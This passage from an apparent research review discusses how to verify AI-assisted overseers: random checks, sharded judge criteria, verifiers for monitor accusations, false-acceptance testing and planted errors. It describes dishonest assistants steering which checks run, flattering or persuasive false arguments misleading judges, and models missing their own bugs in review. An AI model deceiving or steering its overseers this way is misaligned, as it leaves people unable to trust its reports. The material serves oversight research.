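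Zhang and colleagues go further and count what the assistant says as evidence only if it passes a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim. The overseer may still ask for explanations, but uses them only to choose later checks. The assistant can influence that choice, so some checks must be random. In the earlier example of a schedule that violates one of 20 requirements, 60 random checks miss the problem about 5% of the time. If the overseer picks at random only half the time and otherwise follows a dishonest assistant's suggestions, 60 checks miss it about 22% of the time, and it takes 119 checks to get back to 5%. This approach works well for schedules, but for many tasks nobody knows how likely a check is to expose an error.

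Model overseers can also skip checks when they have too many to do at once. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, compared one call to a judge that covered every criterion with several calls that each covered a few. On a submission with 116 criteria, splitting them up raised agreement with experts from 0.60 to 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving the single call the same total computing budget did not help. Splitting the criteria also made the judge harder to mislead with flattering descriptions of the work, but it doesn't protect the judge from a persuasive false argument about one criterion.

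Two other designs check the critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's answers, and a critique enters the training data only if it leads the stronger model to a correct answer and passes a test of relevance. This usually filters out persuasive but wrong critiques, but it requires known answers. Li and colleagues use a fixed verifier to check a monitor's accusations. The monitor gains *c* points for exposing real deception, gets 0 for correctly reporting none, and loses *c* for an unsupported claim. A correct report is therefore worth at least *c* more than an incorrect one, and remains the better choice as long as the verifier's average score is never wrong by *c*/2 or more. For an open-ended task, this worst-case error is about as hard to measure as soundness.

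### What to measure before trusting an assisted overseer

A developer should first measure how often the overseer accepts false claims when the assistant argues for them, and how often it rejects true ones, rather than overall accuracy with an honest assistant. Even if the overseer rejects every false claim, the test needs at least 59 of them to show with 95% confidence that the false-acceptance rate is below 5%, and the result applies only to the kind of assistant tested.

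Researchers should split the results by whether the advice was right or wrong, as Jain and colleagues did, and compare them with a group that has no assistant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a useful design for this, in which two groups research a model's answers online and one also gets guidance from the same model on how to evaluate its claims. Comparing the groups isolates the effect of letting a model guide how people check its work.

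The next step is a frozen-verifier test, in which the assistant trains to win a fixed overseer's approval while the developer tracks the false-acceptance rate. Human overseers would keep learning during the test, so the developer would need a new group with the same preparation at each stage.

Measurements should continue after deployment, because the overseer's habits take time to form. A developer can plant errors in ordinary work and record how many the overseer catches and how often it opens the evidence or runs the code. The planted errors should resemble natural ones, because a catch rate for one kind may not apply to the other. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than the bugs people had caught in normal use.

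Planted errors matter most when the assistant and the model it checks are the same, as with OpenAI's code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that developers changed their code after the reviewer's comments 46% of the time when the model had written all of the code and 53% of the time when people had written it. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But these figures count only problems that the reviewer flagged, and their test of how many known bugs it finds uses bugs that people had already found. Neither can reveal the kinds of bugs that the model both writes and misses in review. Detecting those requires errors from an independent source, such as bugs in the model's own code that only a failing test or a later breakdown exposed.
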